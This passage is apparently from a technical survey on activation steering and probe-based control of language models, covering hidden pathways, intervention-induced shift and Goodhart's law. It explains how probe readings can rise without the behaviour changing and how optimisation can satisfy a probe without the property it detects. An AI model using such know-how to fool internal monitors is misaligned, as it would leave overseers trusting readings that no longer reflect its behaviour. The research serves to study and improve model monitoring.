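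Some scores rank features by how their activity varies with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that here, too, the top-ranked features are often not the best ones for steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the first of 39 ranked features barely changed this probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

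The gradient gives a much better forecast. The researchers used the formula above for small edits to predict the effect of ablating single features in four models. This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in 17–35%. Many of the probe's errors were predictions of no change, because it read only the last token and the ablation also edited earlier ones. But when the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's forecast was badly wrong for most features.

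A feature that has the intended effect may also have others. Duan tried to forecast these side effects for 300 features in each of four models, using statistics that require no steering. They include how closely other dictionary directions crowd around the feature's own, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction acts on the output tokens. Duan then steered with each feature and measured two things:

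- Stability is how similar the effect on the output is from one context to another.
- Collateral is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The forecasts had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with a measure of stability, and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features that changed. These are high enough to be useful for screening, but the best single predictor differed between models. It was crowding in GPT-2, while in Llama 3.1 8B the strength of the direct action on output tokens best predicted collateral.

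The benefits of screening also differed between models. In GPT-2, features with good forecasts were more stable on new text and had less collateral than those with bad ones. In Llama, they had about a quarter less collateral but were no more stable. In Pythia, a very small model, the only clear benefit was in stability, and in Gemma 2 2B there was only a slight benefit in collateral. A developer would therefore need to fit and test the screen again for each model and SAE. A good forecast also does not mean the feature does what its label describes, which Duan did not test.

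### When one direction does both

Refusal and sentiment are the usual examples of behaviours that developers can both detect and steer with one direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) could explain why. Across 24 families of concepts, the paper compares the effect of steering with a score for how directly the model's output layer can decode the concept from an earlier layer. For continents, this score reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target by 0.77 in an 8B Llama model. For concepts about odd and even numbers, the score stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

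If a concept's direction already aligns with the output, steering along it makes the matching words more likely. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, and a positive tone favours many of the same words whatever the subject. Correct answers to different questions share no such vocabulary, which may partly explain why steering towards correctness so often fails. A concept with a low alignment score may still be present in the model in a nonlinear form, which a multi-layer probe could detect but a fixed steering vector could not induce.

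How well a direction steers a model also seems to depend on whether it describes what the model is about to do or something about its input. For example, the "style" direction for asking questions steered Zavattari and colleagues' agents well, while the direction for ambiguity hardly steered them at all.

In other cases, a probe's direction can work well for steering. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for internal states that models are also asked to rate numerically. An outside judge, shown pairs of answers, picked the one steered towards the intended state in 63–97% of cases (guessing would give 50%), depending on the model and the state. In 30 of 32 combinations, stronger steering made the judge's choice more reliable.

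*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found similar agreement for mathematical concepts. In its test, a steered model wrote a text, and the concept was then measured while the same model read that text without steering, so steering could not directly raise the measurement. At a modest strength, steering with a concept's vector moved that concept's measurement in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32B model and 36 in a 7B model. With much stronger steering, the agreement broke down, and subtracting a concept's vector raised its measurement instead of lowering it.

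## How an intervention changes the activations it acts on

Strong steering often fails in ways that weak steering does not. The model Bajwa and Poesio steered became incoherent at high strength, and for some mathematical concepts, strongly subtracting a vector raised the measurement it should have lowered. One likely cause is intervention-induced shift, in which strong steering gives the later layers activations unlike any they receive in normal use.

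Intervention-induced shift comes from the controller and can occur even when users send the same inputs as before. Ordinary input shift comes from new inputs. For example, a feature that works in English may fail in French, but the model still computes the French activations without intervention. Intervention-induced shift also grows as the controller acts more strongly. Adding αd, where d has length one, moves an activation by α units. If natural activations vary along d with a standard deviation of 2, then α = 2 leaves most tokens in the usual range, while α = 20 moves every token by ten standard deviations. Collecting more ordinary prompts does not prepare a developer for such activations, because those prompts do not produce them.

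### Unnatural combinations

An activation can be unnatural even if each of its coordinates has a normal value. In the earlier refusal example, natural activations were either (0, 0) or (1, 1). The edited activation, (1, 0), combined normal values in a way that never occurs naturally.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, under very general conditions, activation patching can produce activations outside the natural range. Activation patching copies some coordinates of an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Copying the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc.

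If patching between activations in a region always produces another activation in that region, the region must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately, because patching one coordinate at a time can build any such combination. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Real activations have correlated coordinates, so they are unlikely to form such a box. Some patches will therefore probably leave the natural region, although any particular patch may stay inside it.

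Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class averages, as much steering does.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions carry a chosen variable, then swaps that part of the activation between two runs.

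The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The SAE result involved no steering, so a controller that passes on the SAE's reconstruction shifts the activation even when it changes no feature. Templeton and colleagues' clamping method avoids this shift by adding the reconstruction error back.

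### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

A shift can be harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and we add a vector v to the activation h, where Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a value. Reducing that value from 5 to 2 then has no effect on the output, even if 2 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the activation. However, a probe that reads the value would give a different score.

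Grant and colleagues describe two harmful kinds of divergence. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. A dormant change has no visible effect in some contexts but alters the model's behaviour in others.

A hidden pathway may mislead a researcher who wants to know how the model normally reaches an answer. A developer who only wants a different answer may not care which pathway produces it, but tests on the unsteered model don't show what else the hidden pathway does.

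### A worked example with three units

Grant and colleagues illustrate both problems with a small network. It receives an activation with four coordinates and computes three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a score above 0 means class A. There are two natural activations in each class. The average of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class B activations gives the last two rows:

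| Case | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Steering moves both class B activations into class A. For B1, the whole score comes from u₃, which is inactive on all four natural activations. It activates here because the edit pushes h₄ down to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally. For B2, the score comes from u₁, which also identifies A1. Grant and colleagues' claim that the patch crosses the boundary only through an unnatural circuit is therefore true only of B1.

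Someone who checked only the outputs would see two successes. The steered B1 even has the higher score.

### A change that appears only in another context

To show a dormant change, Grant and colleagues add a third class and a number c that comes from the context. The network now computes three outputs and picks the largest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

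| Case | Output A | Output B | Output C | Class C wins if c is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.25 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.5 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.25 |
| B1 steered | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B2 steered | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | 1.25 |

When c is 0.5, both steered activations give class A, as intended. When c is 1, the steered B1 gives class C, which no natural activation does in that context. The hidden unit has lowered the amount of context needed to trigger class C. This does not happen with the steered B2, because its hidden units have the same values as A1's.

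A developer who tested the steering only in contexts with c below 0.75 would find nothing wrong. In a language model, the context is the rest of the conversation, and nobody can test every conversation. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that could affect the output.

### Natural-sized and oversized edits

The small network shows that hidden pathways are possible, but its designers chose the weights to produce them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares two kinds of intervention in language models with about 7 billion parameters: an edit that the model used in its later computation, and steering vectors that changed the answer only at an unnatural size.

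The first edit is applied to a Qwen2.5-Coder 7B model trained to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token that records this bit, the edit adds the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 dimensions, and leaves the written token unchanged. If the model uses the edited value, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state.

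This happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in 16 random dimensions. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's next state changed accordingly. When they copied in a real activation from a run that had continued differently, under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the copied run's continuation in 20%. A fixed push towards one answer would not produce this pattern. The edit is no larger than the natural difference between the two average activations.

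The other test used function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. Each prompt gave ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. A shuffled version paired the words with the wrong translations, and steering had to restore the right answer. Shih and colleagues measured how much each edit raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative. They scaled the score so that 1 equals the gain from copying the unshuffled prompt's final-token activations into the chosen layer and every later layer.

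| Edit at a single layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

In Qwen, the full-strength steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the correct and the shuffled prompt. In Llama, they were 26 times as long. The successful steering therefore did not recreate the activation that the model has at that layer when it performs the task.

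In Qwen, the effect was not specific to the chosen direction. Three other structured directions of the same length, including one from another task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, while a random direction reached 0.175. In Llama, the effect was much more specific to the function vector, and the comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085.

The two kinds of edit differed in ways that could not be seen from the output alone. On the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, not far below the first edit's 80%. But the function vector was 2.19 times as large as the first edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the state.

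These results come from one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues chose each layer because steering worked well there. The model may represent the translation task across several layers or tokens, which would explain why copying a single activation had no effect. Other steering vectors may work at much smaller sizes.

### Edits close to natural activations

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that far smaller edits were effective. They studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer it has just given. Steering with vectors only 6% or 15% as long as the activation, at the line break after the answer, raised or lowered the stated confidence.

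They then checked whether the edits had left the natural range. They calculated the cosine between the original and the edited activation, which is 1 if both point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths. For comparison, they calculated the same figures for pairs of natural activations at that token from 3,000 questions. At layer 25, where steering worked best, the results were:

| Comparison | Cosine | Length ratio |
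|---|---:|---:|
| Natural pairs, middle 90% | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Steering at 6% | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Steering at 15% | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all of this steering stayed within natural variation, but the figures support that only for the weaker setting. The stronger setting turned the activation by roughly 7 degrees, whereas 95% of natural pairs differ by less than about 4 degrees.

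The paper's other evidence is more convincing. Steering one token later shifted the activations by a similar amount but did not change the stated confidence, so a general disruption of the model cannot explain the effect. Replacing the activation after the answer with a real one from a different question also moved the model's confidence towards the level it had stated for that question. Each copied activation was natural for its position, though it did not match the surrounding text. Control can therefore work without an unnatural activation, at least for a property that the model represents at a single token.

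### What distance checks miss

Cosine and length take little enough compute to check for every edit, but they are weak tests. Suppose an activation has length 100, and natural activations vary along a perpendicular direction with a standard deviation of 1. An edit of 5 units in that direction is five standard deviations, far outside the normal range. But the cosine is 0.9988 and the length ratio is 1.001, and both would pass as natural in the table above because the edit leaves a large part of the activation unchanged.

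A more sensitive check measures the distance to the nearest natural activations, though even an exact distance may not separate harmful edits from harmless ones. In the three-unit network, the steered B1 and B2 are both about 0.87 from the nearest natural activation, but only B1 uses the silent unit.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found the same weakness in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then edited activations to change the model's choice of a pronoun or verb form. They switched the pathways off to identify which successful edits depended on them.

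On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance detected edits that worked through a planted pathway with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Its highest AUROC on either task was 0.62. Edits that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than edits that worked in the normal way. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small edits change the decision, while edits that worked normally often had to be larger.

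The proposed alternative is a test on the later layers. It reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. When the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, the test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of neurons helped in only some of these cases. The test also needs an extra run and a choice between two fixed answers, so it would be hard to apply to free-form text at runtime.

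Hidden pathways are a particular risk when a developer optimises an edit for its effect on the output. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with planted pathways that had visible effects on single neurons, 81–100% of its successful edits on the pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways. A steering vector trained on outputs could also work through a hidden pathway if the model naturally has one.

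It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary models. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range. The edits included adding the class-mean difference at up to five times its natural size, so this result is encouraging for steering. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases where every neuron stayed within its natural range, so it would have missed nearly all natural cases of that kind.

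One exception occurred in Qwen2.5 7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it normally found and from the one to four directions along which natural activations varied most. About 30% of its remaining successes on the verb task then depended on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen could not confirm that these were harmful because they had no known pathway to switch off.

### Shift across many tokens

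Some measures compare whole sets of activations rather than single ones. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares how often each SAE feature fires. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens in one set and a share q in the other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for that feature is:

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

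The result is 0 if the two rates are equal, and 1 if the feature always fires in one set and never in the other. For rates of 10% and 50%, it is about 0.15. The total divergence is the sum of these values over all features.

Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 towards particular types of question, such as how to implement a proposal. As the strength increased, the divergence from the target type first fell and then rose. Four later layers showed the same pattern, so the rest of the network did not cancel the shift. An edit at one token had little lasting effect on the next token's activation, though small effects may build up over a long answer. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended type in the generated text, but fluency declined at high strengths.

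Morise's method uses the same divergence to limit the edit. When selecting features for a steering vector, it rejects any that would move the firing rates too far from those of general text. A stricter limit did not always preserve fluency better, partly because the limit applies to each new feature and not to the finished vector. As a runtime check, the divergence cannot flag a single bad edit, because estimating firing rates takes many tokens. It can also miss unnatural combinations of features, because it treats each feature separately.

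### Keeping edits close to natural activations

The simplest correction restores the activation's original length after the edit:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) includes in its comparisons a method that rescales the edited activation to its original length. If an edit changes (0, 10) to (10, 10), the length rises from 10 to 14.1, and rescaling gives about (7.1, 7.1). This restores the length, but the activation has still turned by 45 degrees. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also restores the length, and limits the turn on tokens whose activations are nearly perpendicular to the steering direction. This limit reduces unnecessary changes to text that has little to do with the target.

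Another option is to project the edited activation back onto the natural region, but this can also remove the intended effect. In the three-unit network, the natural region for class A is the line between A1 and A2. Both steered activations project onto its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0. The projection therefore cancels both changes of class, including the one that used an ordinary unit. Grant and colleagues take the lost effect as evidence that the original change came from divergence, but here the midpoint is the average of class A, and the network still does not classify it as class A.

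Training can also keep edits close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a loss that compares the edited activation ĥ with h*, the average of natural activations that have the intended properties:

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

With a small weight on this loss, DAS produced less divergence on the 7B model and was just as accurate. On an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, those with lower divergence also tended to be more accurate on classes outside the training set. But the method requires natural examples of the intended result. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

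Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activations in the later layers, where hidden pathways take effect. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, at least 98.5% of DAS successes had come mainly through easily visible planted pathways. The penalty cut that share to under 5% and lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. It worked because the model also had a genuine route to the answer. When they blocked DAS from using that route, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathways. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

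All of these methods are based on moving activations in a straight line, but natural activations can lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in calendar order. A straight line between two days on opposite sides passes through the middle of the loop, where there are no natural activations. A controller that adjusts its steering strength would often stop in this empty region.

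Along the straight line, the model's probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along a curve fitted to the natural activations, the probability moved through the days in order. Across four tasks with days, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than steering along a straight line did.

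Fitting the curve requires a concept with known values in a known order, which refusal and deception don't obviously have. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved region from activations without labels for these values, but that region may not cover prompts unlike those in the training data.

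## What a reading is worth after the model has been steered

Many controllers, including activation capping, push activations along the same direction they measure. The push raises the reading directly, whether or not the model's behaviour changes, so the new reading isn't evidence that the intervention worked. This is true even when the edit keeps activations close to natural ones.

### A reading that moves by construction

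A linear probe with weights w and offset b gives an activation h the score:

g(h) = w·h + b

If a controller adds a direction v at strength α, the score becomes:

g(h + αv) = g(h) + α(w·v)

To reach a target score g*, the controller sets the right-hand side equal to g* and solves for α:

α = (g* − g(h)) / (w·v)

This strength reaches the target from any activation, as long as w·v is not zero. For example, a target probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score of ln(0.9999/0.0001), or about 9.21. If an activation scores −1.8 and w·v is 0.5, the controller needs α ≈ 22 to raise the score to 9.21.

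This derivation uses neither the later layers nor the text the model writes. The rule would work just as well for a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, even though such a probe corresponds to no behaviour that steering could control.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *RAPTOR* to steer a model with logistic probes for truth, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment. They counted a steering attempt as successful if the probe's own probability ended at 0.9999 or higher, or at 0.0001 or lower when steering away from the concept. The success rate was 100% in all eight settings, across 12,160 combinations of prompt and layer.

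The perfect score shows that the software applied the formula correctly, not that the model became more hateful, sarcastic or truthful. The steering strengths are more informative because they measure how far each activation had to move. The median ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across settings, but the largest was 249, and an intervention that strong could cause a large shift.

After steering, a probe's reading can differ widely from the model's behaviour. In the only example Gao and colleagues print of steering towards hate speech, the model wrote that understanding diverse perspectives makes society more inclusive. They also had another language model rate steered movie reviews from 1 to 10 for the intended sentiment, without being told which method had produced them. On the 160 cases where every method produced valid text, the average rating was 1.74 without steering and 2.88 with their probes.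 Steering did change the text, but the change was small given that it had moved the probe's reading to near certainty.

A competing method for finding directions scored 2.14. Gao and colleagues' advantage over it more likely comes from a direction better aligned with what the model uses to express sentiment than from stronger control of the probe's score, which is the explanation they give. Both methods set their strength with the same rule, so each should reach the target on its own probe.

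### How far the behaviour moves

Suppose the behaviour depends on how far an activation extends along a direction d, while the probe reads along a direction p. Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.1. If a controller adds 10p, the changes are:

- reading: 10(p·p) = 10
- behaviour: 10(p·d) = 1

The probe's direction is 0.1 times d plus about 0.995 times a perpendicular direction that has no effect on the behaviour. The push moves the activation by 1 along d, which adds 0.1 to the reading. The other 9.9 comes from movement along the perpendicular direction. In general, the share of the reading's rise that comes through d is the square of the cosine between d and the probe's direction, here 1%.

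The probe may still be an excellent detector on unsteered text. If the two parts normally rise and fall together, a high reading reliably accompanies the behaviour. Steering breaks this link because it moves the two parts in a different, fixed ratio. A developer who looked up the steered reading in a calibration table built from unsteered data would conclude that the behaviour had changed about as much as it does in unsteered text with the same reading.

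To move the behaviour by 10 along this probe, the controller would have to add 100p, which may take the activation far outside its natural range. If the cosine were −0.1, adding p would raise the reading but reduce the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies such vectors for several models and concepts, and improves a steering method by reversing their sign.

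A measure taken somewhere other than where the steering is applied avoids the direct effect of steering, but it can have other faults. For example, two steering measures contradicted each other in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy tests.

### Readings and choices that moved together

Steering along a probe's direction can also change the behaviour by a predictable amount. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens (the game's currency) and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning n tokens. The switching point is the n at which the model takes the gamble half the time. The unsteered model switched at about 125, compared with 100 for a risk-neutral player.

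The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model would take the gamble. They then steered along the probe's direction, but did not use its score to set the strength. Instead, they tried several strengths, observed the model's choices, and narrowed the search until the switching point was close to the target. With this method they could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. Because the search stops only when the error is small, that figure mainly shows that a suitable strength exists for each target, not that the same strength would produce the same attitude to risk in a different gamble.

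The probe's average reading fell as the target switching point rose, as it should if a high reading means a taste for risk. Steering along the probe's direction would produce this trend by itself. Stronger evidence that the readings track behaviour is that, at every target, they were higher for answers that took the gamble than for answers that refused it. Steering at a constant strength adds the same amount to every reading, so it cannot create a gap between choices made at that strength.

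Even this gap may arise partly because the probe detected words the model had already written. Fan and colleagues computed the post-steering readings by passing the prompt and the finished answer, which states the choice, through the model again.

Control was less exact for creativity. When the researchers requested a score of 3 out of 10 on ideas for using a brick, GPT-5 rated the ideas about 4.0 on average, and when they requested 9, it rated them about 8.2. The rating therefore rose by only about 0.7 for each point requested. GPT-5 had also labelled the probe's training data, so the steering may partly reflect how GPT-5 in particular rates creativity. Fan and colleagues suggest that creativity involves several abilities that a single direction cannot fully represent.

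### Goodhart's law

Economists met a similar problem in monetary policy. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. For example, if a government starts to manage a measure of the money supply because it has always tracked inflation, banks and borrowers may adjust, and the measure may then stop tracking inflation.

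Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can fail when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describe them in similar terms. For a probe, they would be:

- **Regressional:** The reading is a mixture of the behaviour and error, so cases chosen for their high readings also tend to have large errors.
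- **Extremal:** The reading tracks the behaviour in the normal range but not beyond it. Strong steering can leave that range, and may then change the output through a hidden pathway.
- **Causal:** The reading and the behaviour go together, but changing one does not change the other. Holding a match to a thermometer raises its reading without warming the room.
- **Adversarial:** Someone, or some training process, exploits the difference between the reading and the behaviour. Optimisation against a probe can produce activations that satisfy the probe without the property it was built to detect.

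The causal variant best describes a reading that the steering itself has moved. A push along a probe direction that the later layers ignore changes the reading without changing the model's output. The reading is then misleading even if the push is small and the probe has made no errors on natural data.

The regressional variant applies when a system selects among answers without editing any activations. Suppose the reading M is the sum of the true quality G and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. If the reading is m, the expected quality is:

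m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a reading of 4 has an expected quality of 2. The reading is twice the expected quality, but answers with higher readings are still better on average, so a modestly accurate probe can be useful for withholding doubtful answers even if steering with it has no effect.

Selection can also fail if large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure with added error. Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest readings come mostly from error, and among them, higher readings go with lower quality. A developer who keeps only the best-scoring answer out of thousands takes more of this risk than one who discards the worst third.

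The same paper treats overfitting, in which a system learns quirks of its training data, as another case of Goodhart's law. Kirin's reward-trained steering fits this description because it raised the reward but not success on new puzzles.

### Performative prediction

Goodhart's law is a warning and does not explain what happens next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical framework for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate raises that risk, so a prediction that was accurate for past loans is wrong for the new one.

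Let θ stand for the settings of the predictive model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions. The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that best fits the data produced by its own use, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

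Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ with a biased coin. In one of two equally common situations, the chance of heads is ½ + μ + εθ, and the model predicts ½ + θ. In the other situation, μ and θ have the opposite sign. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. With squared error as the loss, the best fit to the data from an old model is:

θ_new = μ + εθ_old

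If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model trained before anyone uses its predictions has θ = 0.2 and gives heads a 70% probability. Once people act on this prediction, the true chance becomes 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%, and so on. θ settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where both the prediction and the true chance are 75%.

The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. At this value, the model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. It is less well calibrated than the stable model, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its predictions push the coin's true chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

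Retraining does not always settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for convergence to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the loss's slope changes as the data or the model change. In other words, the data must not shift too much in response to each new model.

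A stable point can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of all models whenever ε is above γ/(2β). If ε is also below γ/β, retraining is sure to converge to that model.

### Where the analogy to steering holds

The analogy is closest when a developer retrains a probe on activations from a steered model. The old probe determined the steering that shaped those activations, and the new probe will lead to different steering. A stable probe would be accurate on the activations produced by steering with it, but an ordinary probe may not be.

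Retraining the probe can help only if the labels come from an outcome measure. In the earlier two-coordinate example of refusal, pushing the first coordinate changes (0, 0) to (1, 0) without causing a refusal, because the later layers use only the second. If a developer labels the steered cases by what the model did, (1, 1) is a refusal and (1, 0) is not. The first coordinate is the same in both cases, so the retrained probe has to read the second, which is also the one that works for steering. If the developer labels the cases with the old probe instead, both count as refusals and the retrained probe repeats the mistake.

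One round is enough here because there are only two coordinates. A language model's activation has thousands, many of which may correlate with a behaviour without causing it, so retraining might take many rounds or never converge. A gate can also make ε large, because if many tokens score close to its threshold, a small change in the probe can switch steering on or off for all of them.

In the bank example, the prediction changes the outcome, since a higher rate causes more defaults. Steering along a probe's direction, however, may change the activation without changing the outcome. This is closer to strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of their framework. In strategic classification, people change their recorded features to get a better decision, for example by opening an extra bank account to improve a credit score, whereas in steering the developer's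 own software changes the features.

Performative risk also measures only how well a model predicts. A bank whose interest rates made every customer default could predict defaults perfectly. Similarly, a probe could be accurate on steered activations while the steering makes the answers worse.

### Models that recover from steering

In the cases discussed so far, the reading moved more than the behaviour because the later layers responded weakly to the steering. The behaviour can also return to normal partway through an answer while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*.

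Researchers asked models to explain simple things, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every token of the answer with an SAE feature for an unrelated topic. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one answer, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. A judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

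Of 4,877 steered answers from this model, 7.4% contained an explicit restart, and 3.8% contained one that improved the answer. The rate of improvement was below 1% in four smaller models. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The effect does not depend on SAE features, since steering vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

Off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart need not mean that the model has detected the edit to its activations. In a control experiment, the same model continued the openings of steered answers in which it had restarted, but this time without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in the matching steered condition. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

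A second control tested why the answer stays on topic after a restart, although the steering continues. Recent on-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely, so the researchers compared three continuations, all under steering:

| Text before the scored part | Average relevance score |
|---|---:|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart (the text after it is scored) | 54.5 |

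On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from a process inside the model, or from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text.

Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. The reduction also appeared on 20 new prompts. But most restarts remained after the ablation, and many of the features have no clear connection with being off topic.

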